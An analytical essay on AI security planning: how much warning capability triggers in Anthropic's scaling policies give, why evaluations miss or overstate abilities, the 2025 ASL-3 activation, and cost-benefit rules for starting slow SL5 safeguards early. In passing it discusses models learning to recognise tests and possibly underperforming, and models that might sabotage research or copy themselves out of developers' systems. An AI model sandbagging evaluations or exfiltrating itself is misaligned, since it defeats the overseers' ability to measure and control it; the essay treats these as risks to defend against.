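In September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a buffer large enough that a model just reaching the trigger would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute with the same hardware.

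To convert this into time, one has to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of size *B* lasts

warning time in years = log *B* ÷ log *g*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold yearly growth as its example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts about five months.

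Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives a higher estimate of average growth between 2018 and 2024, roughly 35-fold a year. The figure combines 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from algorithms and an informally estimated threefold gain from improvements made after the main training. At that rate the buffer lasts six months, or three if the pace of progress doubles.

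The developer gets the full buffer only if it tests a model just as the model reaches the trigger. Anthropic's rule in 2023 was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Anthropic made the buffer bigger than the fourfold step so that it could safely keep training while the tests ran. But if a model was just below the trigger at one test, up to three months could pass before the next, and the warning would be that much shorter.

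In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and found that the shorter interval made teams run tests often when they should have been improving them. The longer interval is a reasonable trade for accuracy, but it reduces warning time. The table gives the worst case in months, assuming steady growth. The last column is hypothetical, because Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer when it changed the interval.

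| Yearly growth in effective compute | Full sixfold buffer | Left after the longest gap under the 2023 rule | Left if the gap can be six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 81-fold (twice as fast) | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 35-fold | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,225-fold (twice as fast) | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At the faster rates, effective compute grows fourfold in less than six months, so the developer has to test earlier under the fourfold rule. The developer then has to run the tests and interpret the results. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for this, which in the worst case at 81-fold growth uses up nearly all the remaining warning.

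The slow safeguards would need a very large buffer. Three years' warning requires a buffer of 729-fold (9³) if growth is ninefold a year, and almost 43,000-fold if it is 35-fold. A trigger that early would fire on a model three years behind the dangerous one. To start construction because of that result, the developer would have to assume that progress would continue at the same rate for three years, which it could assume without running the test.

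Anthropic's first policy already had this problem. Alongside the sixfold buffer, the company outlined the security it might need at ASL-4, including rooms built to intelligence agencies' standards, and guessed that this would take "multiple years of advance planning". It said that higher levels might need a larger buffer or a test at every doubling of effective compute. However, testing more often can only help a developer use more of the buffer it already has.

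### Tests that miss what a model can do

All of these figures depend on a developer being able to measure how far a model is from the dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no technique for predicting the distance with confidence and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Its new policy kept a precise buffer only as an aspiration.

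Capabilities can also improve while the measure a developer tracks barely changes. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss at predicting text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer that measured its buffer by pretraining loss would have thought o3 had used almost none of it. In a later policy, Anthropic partly allowed for this by also counting calendar months, because it had no measure for improvements made after pretraining.

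A test may also fail to bring out an ability the model already has. Some of Anthropic's tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or try several times and keep the best attempt. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. But it informally estimates that improvements made after the main training add a threefold gain in a year. If a test missed a gain of that size, a sixfold buffer would shrink to twofold, and at ninefold annual growth the warning would fall from ten months to less than four.

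Thieves have longer than testers to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy included some margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it, but the company said the size of such improvements was very difficult to estimate.

Painter calls most developers' argument for safety an "inability argument". They give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails, and conclude that it can't do the dangerous thing. This works only while they can find tasks that it fails. METR spent months creating RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that would occupy a skilled human for eight hours. By early 2025, models were already doing about as well as the humans had in their first two hours. Painter expected inability arguments to become harder to make for almost every threat, and suggested that some triggers might have to depend on incident reports or how people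 were using the models.

Models may also come to recognise tests. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 comparison of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. To hide an ability, a model would first need to know when someone was testing it, though the result doesn't mean these models deliberately underperformed in the capability tests.

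Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding test. A test that overstates ability sets off the trigger early, which gives the developer more time but also raises the risk of spending money on a false alarm.

Anthropic couldn't measure how far a model was from the threshold, so it changed its policy. From October 2024, it had to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could make a convincing case that the model was well below it. Uncertainty alone was now enough to meet the trigger, and this happened seven months later.

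### The ASL-3 episode

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is a well-documented example of a trigger firing, and it followed at least 20 months of preparation. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security made non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and states unable to do so "without significant expense". It was already working on the measures and expected to need them within a year or two.

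In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans and said many of the security measures were already in place. The measures included requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, blocking unapproved software on staff computers, planting fake weights to catch intruders and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. For misuse, the company was building filters that would check users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared.

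Anthropic also began its final preparations before a test required them. In February 2025, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged far enough below the capability threshold that its existing safeguards were adequate. But the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protection even if it hadn't established that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready early and expected the first version of the protection to need corrections. Before launching the next model, it tested the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered rewards to outsiders who could get past them.

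Anthropic announced the activation of ASL-3 on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). Some outside testers had found the model different in kind from any they had tested. Anthropic was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3, and said that deciding this takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. By then the company had more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

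Anthropic's most experimental control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, was still "preliminary". The October plan hadn't mentioned it. Anthropic expected that "over time" the limit would make it very difficult to copy the weights out unnoticed.

Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had also narrowed the list of attackers that the new security had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the version of 14 May excluded every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. State programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were also out of scope, although the company had promised in 2023 to make theft expensive for states.

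Anthropic excluded the insiders because it judged that they add little to the risk. It argued that the weapons threat at ASL-3 comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every request is more likely to cause that than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is plausible for amateur weapon-makers, though a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

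Lack of time may be another reason Anthropic's security standard was lower than some people had expected. Karnofsky later wrote that some had believed the company was aiming for security that even technically sophisticated employees with access to the weights couldn't defeat. He thought this would have been unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. If so, part of the shortfall was absorbed by a lower standard, and Anthropic never had to pause. Outsiders could easily miss such a shortfall, because the company could still announce, on the day it needed to, that it had met the standard.

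It is unclear how much warning this trigger gave, because nobody knows when the danger began or will begin. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and the results of a large randomised trial were yet to come. The trigger may have fired many months early, or Claude Opus 4 may have been dangerous from the start, though nobody could prove it.

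An early and uncertain trigger is good enough for a filter or a set of access rules, because the company can relax them if the danger turns out to be remote. But the episode is a poor guide to slow safeguards. The controls Anthropic described were mostly software, procedures and office security, and even those took 20 months to prepare. If SL5 takes two to five years, and Anthropic had spent those 20 months on it instead, the company would still have needed another 4 to 40 months when Claude Opus 4 was ready.

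### How fast capabilities are growing

Some capabilities have recently grown much faster than a developer could build a secure site. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. A developer that wanted 30 months' notice of the higher score would have needed it in March 2024, over a year before Tier 4 existed.

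Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check many of the answers, which makes it easier to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took a broader view, fitting several kinds of curve to the history of four capability measures and checking how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

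The most dramatic figures are for OpenAI's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives their pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If a developer had set a trigger 0.02 above the loss it considered dangerous (a gap invented for illustration), the trigger would have given about eleven months' warning at the old rate and seven weeks at the new one.

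Part of this may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company was catching up, and progress should slow again once the backlog is gone. That would be reassuring for a trigger set in 2027, but it would not have helped a developer relying on a ten-month buffer while the backlog cleared, because two years of progress in a few months would use up that buffer whatever the cause.

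Two broader capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not, according to a METR note of 5 December described in the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR tentatively suggests that the measures diverged because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If the indices are the better guide to danger, warning time has shrunk much less than one would infer from the loss figures.

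Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, anyone predicting a trigger from the number of chips a company owns would expect it later than it arrives.

Some evidence points the other way. In July 2026, researchers reported early evidence from tests that AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with critical parts of the research process. A second model, run with different software around it, failed in the same ways.

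This suggests that such agents couldn't yet replace top AI researchers. But FrontierMath scores rose quickly, so it is weaker evidence about how long that will remain true. Even if AI does only the engineering, it may speed up a laboratory a good deal. A developer with slow safeguards to build would be unwise to count on a sixfold buffer to last ten months, though the evidence doesn't support cutting the estimate to a seventh of that.

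### A threshold that shortens its own warning

The automated R&D threshold is harder to plan for, because models close to it may already be speeding up the research that will take their successors past it. Suppose effective compute is growing ninefold a year when a model enters a sixfold buffer, and help from AI doubles the speed of progress halfway through. The first half of the buffer lasts five months and the second half two and a half, so the developer gets a little over seven months instead of the ten it expected. If AI made progress four times as fast, the developer would get six months. It would discover the speedup only after it had used up half the buffer.

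One of Anthropic's two tests for this threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation has plausibly helped to cause. The company can apply the test when it observes the doubling or when it expects one. If it waits to observe the doubling, the trigger will give no warning, because the acceleration will already have begun. If it acts earlier, it has to rely on a forecast. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. For slow safeguards, an earlier threshold is more useful than one that is easier to measure.

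The capability is also difficult to measure directly. METR (2026) says that most good tests of AI training research have either no human score for comparison or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of human work. It adds that a model might solve textbook problems without being able to improve a leading developer's algorithms. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the first AI research threshold in its policy at the time. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

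Reports from inside the companies suggest that AI is speeding up AI development, but it is hard to estimate from them when a model will cross the threshold. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in one study and fourfold in another, both with strong warnings about their reliability. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might come before most institutions were ready. Even a reliable fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't show whether a model was past the threshold, because doubling what researchers put in doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes.

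A sudden acceleration would also shorten the warning for every other danger. Anthropic expects that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. A developer's buffer for biological weapons that was sensible under ninefold growth might last only weeks. The developer would need several safeguards at about the same time, and the same security staff would have to build them.

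### Spies who start early

The warning times discussed so far end when a model becomes dangerous. That end point suits a filter, because nobody can misuse an ability the model doesn't have. But spies can prepare before there is anything worth stealing. A state can get an agent hired, recruit an employee who is short of money, or hide a flaw in a supplier's equipment, and then wait. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* describes an SL5 attacker as having several years for such an operation.

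For safeguards against this kind of preparation, warning time can be negative. Suppose a trigger fires ten months before a model becomes dangerous, and a state needs 24 months (an invented figure) to get an agent into a position close to the weights. To keep the agent out, the developer's vetting has to be working 14 months before the trigger fires, so the warning time is minus 14 months. If the developer begins an eight-month vetting process when the trigger fires, the shortfall is 8 − (−14) = 22 months, and faster vetting could reduce it to 14 months at best.

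A larger buffer would help, but it would have to cover the attacker's preparation as well as the developer's. With 24 months of preparation and eight of vetting, the trigger would have to fire 32 months before the danger. If growth is ninefold a year, that would require a buffer of about 350-fold.

Protection that comes late still has some value. A developer can screen its existing staff again, replace suspect equipment, rebuild its software from trusted sources and move the weights to a new site that few people may enter. A spy who had joined as an ordinary researcher might then lose access before the model became dangerous. But screening doesn't catch everyone, and a developer can't easily tell whether it has removed every hidden flaw. If a state had already compromised the supplier of the new site's chips, the new site would be compromised too.

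This makes it risky to base security only on what the current model can do. Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 security covers because stealing an ASL-3 model would add little to the danger. That reasoning doesn't cover an employee recruited by a state in 2025 who still has access when the company trains a model that can automate its research.

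## Working out when to start

If safeguards take years to build and the trigger gives a developer only months, it has to start some of the work based on a forecast. How confident the forecast must be depends on how the expense of building a secure facility too early compares with the harm of not having one when it's needed. Inventory theorists have studied this kind of choice for decades, and their simplest rule uses only two costs and a probability.

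### The cost of a month's delay

Let *h* be the loss from each year the safeguard is ready before the developer needs it, and *p* the loss from each year it is late. Let *L* be the lead time, and *F*(*t*) the probability that the developer will need the safeguard by date *t*. A developer that starts now will have the safeguard at now + *L*, so it needs to know *F*(now + *L*).

Suppose the developer puts off the start by a month, which makes the safeguard ready a month later.

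- With probability *F*, the developer already needs the safeguard by the original completion date. It then goes without it for an extra month, which costs *p*/12.
- With probability 1 − *F*, the developer doesn't need it yet. The safeguard then stands idle for a month less, which saves *h*/12.

(The need could also arise during the extra month, but this matters less and less as the delay gets shorter.) The developer shouldn't delay if the expected cost is at least as large as the expected saving, or *F* × *p* ≥ (1 − *F*) × *h*. Dividing both sides by *F* and *h* gives the rule. Start now if

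*p*/*h* ≥ (1 − *F*)/*F*.

| Probability of needing the safeguard by now + *L* | How many times worse a late year must be than an early one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

A developer can therefore have good reason to start even if it thinks the danger will probably not arrive in time to matter. If it puts the chance that the danger will arrive in time at 5%, it should start as long as being a year late is at least 19 times as bad as being a year early.

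The longer a safeguard takes to build, the less alarming the forecast has to be to justify starting it, because *F* is measured at a later date. Someone who sees a 10% chance of needing protection within two years and a 25% chance within five should require a ratio of 9 to start a two-year project, but only 3 to start a five-year one.

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) applies it to a company that makes machines for chip factories and has to decide when to start work on an order that the customer may still postpone or cancel. The company can "wait and be late or rush and be wrong". Without cancellations, the paper's equation reduces to *F* = *h*/(*h* + *p*), which is the same rule rearranged.

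### Whose costs count

Cohen and colleagues estimated from the machine-maker's delivery times that it treated finishing a month early as about three times as costly as finishing a month late. The estimate assumes that the company balanced its costs rationally. Ignoring cancellations, a company with those costs should not start work until the chance that the machine will be late reaches 75%. But the estimate covers only the machine-maker's own costs, and a customer could lose the output of a whole production line while it waited.

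AI companies are in a similar position if Nevo is right that they suffer only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose being a year late does the public 20 times as much harm as being a year early, and the company bears a fifth of the harm from being late but the whole cost of being early. The public would want the company to start once *F* reached about 5%, but the company would wait until it reached 20%.

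A promise to pause narrows this gap, because the company then goes a year without new models for each year its safeguards are late. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it reduced its own *p* but not the public's. The change may have been small in practice, since Karnofsky doubts that such a promise would have slowed any leading company down much.

The same problem can arise between a developer and its chipmaker. If a developer says it may want new security features in 2029, that is only a forecast. Cohen and colleagues found that the supplier they studied largely ignored forecasts because it feared cancellation. A chipmaker with a similar fear would probably want a paid order before starting work.

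### Lateness that nobody can undo

The rule makes two assumptions that don't fit SL5 well. It assumes that losses rise in a straight line, so that the fifth year late is as bad as the first, and that the developer learns nothing useful before starting.

A thief needs to copy a model only once. If an unprotected model has a 50% chance of being stolen each year, the first late year adds 50 percentage points to the risk, the second adds 25 and the third 12.5. In the extreme case, a spy copies the weights as soon as the dangerous model exists, and the loss is the same whether the safeguard is a day late or five years late. Call that loss *K*. A short delay then does harm only if the need arises during the delay, and the developer should start now if

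yearly chance of the need arising, if it hasn't arisen by now + *L* ≥ *h*/*K*.

If a theft would do $200 billion of damage and starting early costs $1 billion a year (both figures are invented), a 0.5% annual chance of theft is enough to justify starting early.

A developer that is almost certain to finish a safeguard too late for the first dangerous model still has reason to hurry, because the safeguard can protect that model's successors. Developers keep training more capable models, and a thief who has the 2027 model may still badly want the 2029 model, so each further year of delay continues to do harm. This version of the rule implies that such a developer has little reason to hurry, because the theft will probably have already happened, but that is correct only if there is just one model to steal.

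A developer needs a finite estimate, even a rough one, of how bad a catastrophe would be. If it treated the harm as infinite, even a tiny probability of catastrophe would justify starting every safeguard at once, and a developer with a limited number of security engineers would have no way to choose among them.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

A developer that waits may find out that it never needs the facility and save the cost of building it. Arrow and Fisher analysed this kind of benefit in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which looks at decisions about developing wild land. A government that waits can still allow building later, but it can't restore the wilderness once the land is built on. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

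Suppose a facility costs $10 billion (all the numbers here are invented). There is a 20% chance that the developer will need it as soon as it could be finished and an 80% chance that it never will, and in a year the developer will know which. Waiting until then cuts its expected spending by $8 billion, to $2 billion, but carries a 20% chance that the facility will be a year late. The developer should therefore start now only if being a year late would cost at least $40 billion, four times the price of the facility.

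If the answer took two years to arrive, waiting would make the developer two years late, and the threshold would fall to $20 billion a year. If no answer was coming, waiting would save nothing on construction. The case for waiting therefore depends on a clear answer arriving soon.

Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed it comes with time, whatever anyone decides about the land. Information about how fast AI is improving largely arrives this way, since a developer will get it whether or not it has started to build. Information about SL5 itself is different. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company, which learns nothing about whether a drug works by waiting and has to run trials. Likewise, a developer won't learn how much an isolated network slows its researchers until some of them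 try to work on one.

The OECD adds that the benefits lost by waiting may also be irreversible. A developer can't get back stolen model weights, just as it can't get back the money it spent on a building it didn't need.

### Whether slow construction favours waiting

Economists have disagreed about what a long construction time does to this argument. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) considers a factory that costs $6 million and takes at least six years to build, because the firm can't usefully spend more than $1 million a year. The factory earns nothing until it is finished, and its prospective value rises and falls in the meantime. The firm can stop and restart construction at no cost.

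In Majd and Pindyck's main example, the firm should begin only if a finished factory would be worth $11.02 million today, about twice the present value of the construction spending. If the firm could build the factory instantly, the threshold would be about $8.6 million. Slow construction seems to strengthen the case for waiting in large part because the firm gives up earnings while it builds. When Majd and Pindyck allow for those earnings, the speed of construction makes little difference to the threshold.

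Bar-Ilan and Strange argued in 1996 that when the lag is long, greater uncertainty might instead lead a firm to invest sooner. A firm that waits for good news may still be years from having anything to sell when the good times start. If it builds early and the news is bad, it can still abandon the project.

Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found a technical error that affected all of their numerical results. He agreed with their reasoning, but found that uncertainty speeds up investment in fewer cases than they had claimed. His corrected figures still show that a lag removes much of the reason to wait. With prices varying by about 20% a year, a firm that could build instantly should wait for a price about 37% higher than it would need without uncertainty. With a six-year lag, it should wait for a price only about 12% higher.

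Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the same model and found that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, a little uncertainty increases investment, but a lot reduces it.

The closest match to a safeguard is the power company in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000). It pays $100 a year for each kilowatt of idle capacity and $250 for each kilowatt it is short, so building too late costs two and a half times as much as building too early. When a new plant takes one year to build, raising uncertainty about demand from almost none to a great deal delays the next plant by about a year. When a plant takes eight years, the same change brings construction forward slightly. Bar-Ilan and colleagues explain that a company able to build at once risks only having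 a plant it can't use, while a company that needs years to build also risks a shortage it can't quickly fix.

A developer without SL5 has a shortage of this kind. Majd and Pindyck's firm loses some earnings if its factory is late, but the delay doesn't expose it to theft. For security against states, a long construction time therefore probably weakens the case for waiting, unless decisive news is due very soon. Majd and Pindyck's model is more useful to developers for what it shows about the freedom to stop. Each payment buys the option to make the next one, and the threshold for continuing falls as the work proceeds. Once the firm has spent half of the $6 million, it should continue if the finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million, which is less than half the value needed to begin.

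They also describe a 1981 result by Roberts and Weitzman for projects in which each stage reveals more about what the finished product will be worth. Paying for the first stages of such a project can make sense even when the project as a whole looks like a loss, because the firm can stop if the news is bad.

### Paying for the slow parts first

A developer can apply this to SL5 by dividing the work into stages. Suppose the whole safeguard takes three years, near the low end of the plausible range. The slow parts, such as chips, buildings and the ability to vet staff, take the first 30 months, and activating the system takes the last six, in line with the SL5 Task Force's aim. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have given about ten months' warning, or five if progress had been twice as fast.

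| Work done before the trigger | Lead time left | Shortfall with ten months' warning | Shortfall with five months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 26 months | 31 months |
| Half of the slow parts | 21 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| All of the slow parts | 6 months | None, with 4 months to spare | 1 month |

Once the slow parts are finished, a trigger that gives ten months' warning is early enough to complete the rest. The developer can wait for a test result before starting the last stage, though it couldn't before starting the first.

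Staging also changes the costs. Suppose that for each year the full system runs too early, the developer pays one unit to own and maintain the slow parts and loses four units to slower research, because its staff are already working under SL5 restrictions. A late year costs 20 units. For the full system *p*/*h* is 20/5, or 4, so the developer should start only if *F* is at least 20%. If it builds the slow parts and leaves them switched off, *p*/*h* is 20/1, so it should start if *F* is at least about 5%. In both cases *F* is the probability of needing SL5 within three years, because the slow parts have to be ready six months before the rest. A developer that puts this probability at 10% should pay for the slow parts but not the full system.

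This calculation assumes that the developer would activate the system when the trigger fired, even if its rivals carried on as before. If there is only a 50% chance of that, early work prevents half as much harm on average. The ratio then falls from 20 to 10, and the developer should start at about 9%. A trigger that might fire too late has a similar effect. Building early is therefore more worthwhile if the developer has a credible plan for activating the system.

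The developer can also apply the rule to each task separately. In the invented 30-month project described earlier, the developer had to order the chips at the beginning, but the eight months of vetting only had to finish before installation and testing, which took the last six months. The decision to order chips therefore depends on the chance of needing the facility within 30 months, while the decision to start vetting depends on the chance of needing it within 14. A developer could reasonably order the chips today and wait another year before vetting anyone, as long as it kept checking its forecast.

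### What it costs to be early

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, but having one a year too early would cost much less. For example, a $20 billion centre might consist of a $10 billion building and $10 billion of chips that last four years, financed at 5% a year. (The price is at the low end of Nevo's range, and the other figures are invented.) If the centre stood empty for a year, its owner would lose $1 billion in financing costs and $2.5 billion as the chips aged, or $3.5 billion in all.

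But developers need data centres anyway, and could use this one for ordinary work until they needed SL5. Only the extra spending on security would then be wasted. If security is a fifth of the price, with the same split between building and chips, being a year early costs $0.7 billion. At *F* = 20%, being a year late would have to cost $14 billion to justify a centre that sits empty, but only $2.8 billion if the centre is in ordinary use.

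However, a site that has been open to ordinary staff and contractors is harder to trust, because a spy could have hidden something in it years earlier. The developer would have to inspect the site again and perhaps replace some equipment, which would lengthen the last stage.

For a developer that switches on the whole system, slower research is likely to be the largest drawback. If it has a three-month lead and works at 80% of its normal speed, it loses the lead in 15 months. Some kinds of training would also have to change completely. Under the draft standard, developers have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between protected sites that exceeds the data limit. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites training a model together might exchange updates this way once a day.

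Building safeguards far too early costs more per year of lead time than building them slightly too early, because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. A developer that buys secure chips one year too soon can still use them when the danger arrives, but after five years it will probably have to buy them again. It will also have to keep repeating its staff screening. Designs, contracts and trained inspectors last longer, so they are safer to pay for early.

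Early work also takes people away from ordinary security, which is why Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks. If a company at SL3 assigned its best engineers to SL5 for three years, it might lose its weights in an attack that a few routine repairs would have prevented. Money can't fully solve this because experienced security engineers are scarce.

The developer should weigh all this against whatever the safeguard is worth before a state attacks. The draft standard also covers AI models that might try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues say the defences against such models substantially overlap with the defences against states. A developer that worries about both therefore gets some benefit from its spending even if no state attacks.

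Advocates sometimes call early security work "no-regret", meaning that it would be worth doing even if the feared danger never came. In the rule, this means *h* is zero or negative, and the developer should start whatever its forecast. The label fits the software audits and staff screening discussed earlier, and letting fewer people read the weights. It may also fit a cheap design study. It doesn't fit an isolated research network, which greatly reduces productivity from the day it opens, or a large secure site that has no current user.

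A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be a worse use of people's time than other work. "Low-regret" is the more accurate term for most of the slow parts of SL5. They take some resources, so the forecast still matters, but it doesn't have to be confident.

### Which forecasters should agree to start

A safeguard with a three-year lead time would be ready at the end of 2029 if work started in December 2026. A developer therefore needs to know how likely AI is to reach the automated R&D threshold by then.

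Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This implies a probability well above 50% that it will do so by the end of 2029. OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 implies much the same. Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, which is too soon for any slow safeguard begun today to be ready.

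The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes better than any human expert, before 2029. AI would almost certainly pass the automated R&D threshold on the way to such an explosion, so Erdil's probability that AI passes it by the end of 2029 should be at least 20%.

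The table uses the invented costs from the staged example. The 60% figure is a rough reading of Patel's view, and the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Probability by the end of 2029 | Ratio needed | Full SL5 (ratio 4) | Slow parts, certain to be used (ratio 20) | Slow parts, even chance of use (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Patel, roughly) | 0.7 | Start | Start | Start |
| 20% (Erdil, at least) | 4 | Start, just | Start | Start |
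| 10% | 9 | Wait | Start | Start |
| 5% | 19 | Wait | Start, just | Wait |
| 1% | 99 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Patel and Erdil disagree a lot about the future, but given these costs, both should want a developer to start the slow parts now. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the slow parts cost four times as much to own as the example assumes, the ratio falls to 5, and anyone whose probability is above about 17% should still start.

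The median date, which people usually argue about, is a poor guide to this decision. Two people could both name 2040 as the median, while one gives a 20% chance of dangerous AI by 2029 and the other gives 1%. The first should start if the ratio is at least 4, and the second only if it is at least 99. A developer that asks its advisers when they expect dangerous AI should therefore also ask how likely they think it is to arrive within the lead time.

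The value of waiting for news also varies between forecasters. Several bold predictions are for 2027 and 2028, so someone whose estimate is near 5% might sensibly wait a year before deciding. Someone with an estimate of 20%, who faces a ratio of 20, has much less to gain from waiting. A year of disappointing progress would change their decision only if it brought the estimate below 5%, and a developer that had already started could then stop work on the later stages.

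### How far to trust the forecasts

The few past forecasts that bear directly on safeguards have a mixed record. Anthropic's 2023 estimate of when it would need its ASL-3 protections was about right, but Painter came to worry more about automated AI research than about the self-spreading systems that some early policies warned of. Forecasts can also change much faster than anyone can build a secure site, as Patel's did in less than a year.

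Forecasts of need also fail in industries that are far easier to predict. The chip manufacturer that Cohen and colleagues studied forecast its own purchases, at most seven quarters ahead. Of the 143 machines it forecast, it cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. It tended to forecast too many because a shortage would have hurt it badly, while the supplier bore the cost of overestimates. People who call for SL5 usually don't pay for it either, and AI companies have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. Both are reasons to give less weight to the earliest predicted dates.

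But doubts about forecasting apply to late dates as well, and they should move a confident sceptic much further than a confident believer. Suppose a sceptic's own reasoning gives a 1% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2029, but the sceptic admits a one-in-five chance that Patel's 60% is the better estimate. The combined probability is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 13%, and the ratio needed falls from 99 to 7. If a believer at 60% gives the sceptic's estimate the same one-in-five chance of being better, the probability falls only to 48%, and the ratio rises from 0.7 to 1.1. Both should then agree to start the slow parts, even if the developer has only an even chance of using them.

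A firmer sceptic, who gives Patel's view one chance in 20, gets about 4% and needs a ratio of 24. Given the example's costs, the sceptic should oppose building even the slow parts for now and want the developer to spend the money on ordinary security.
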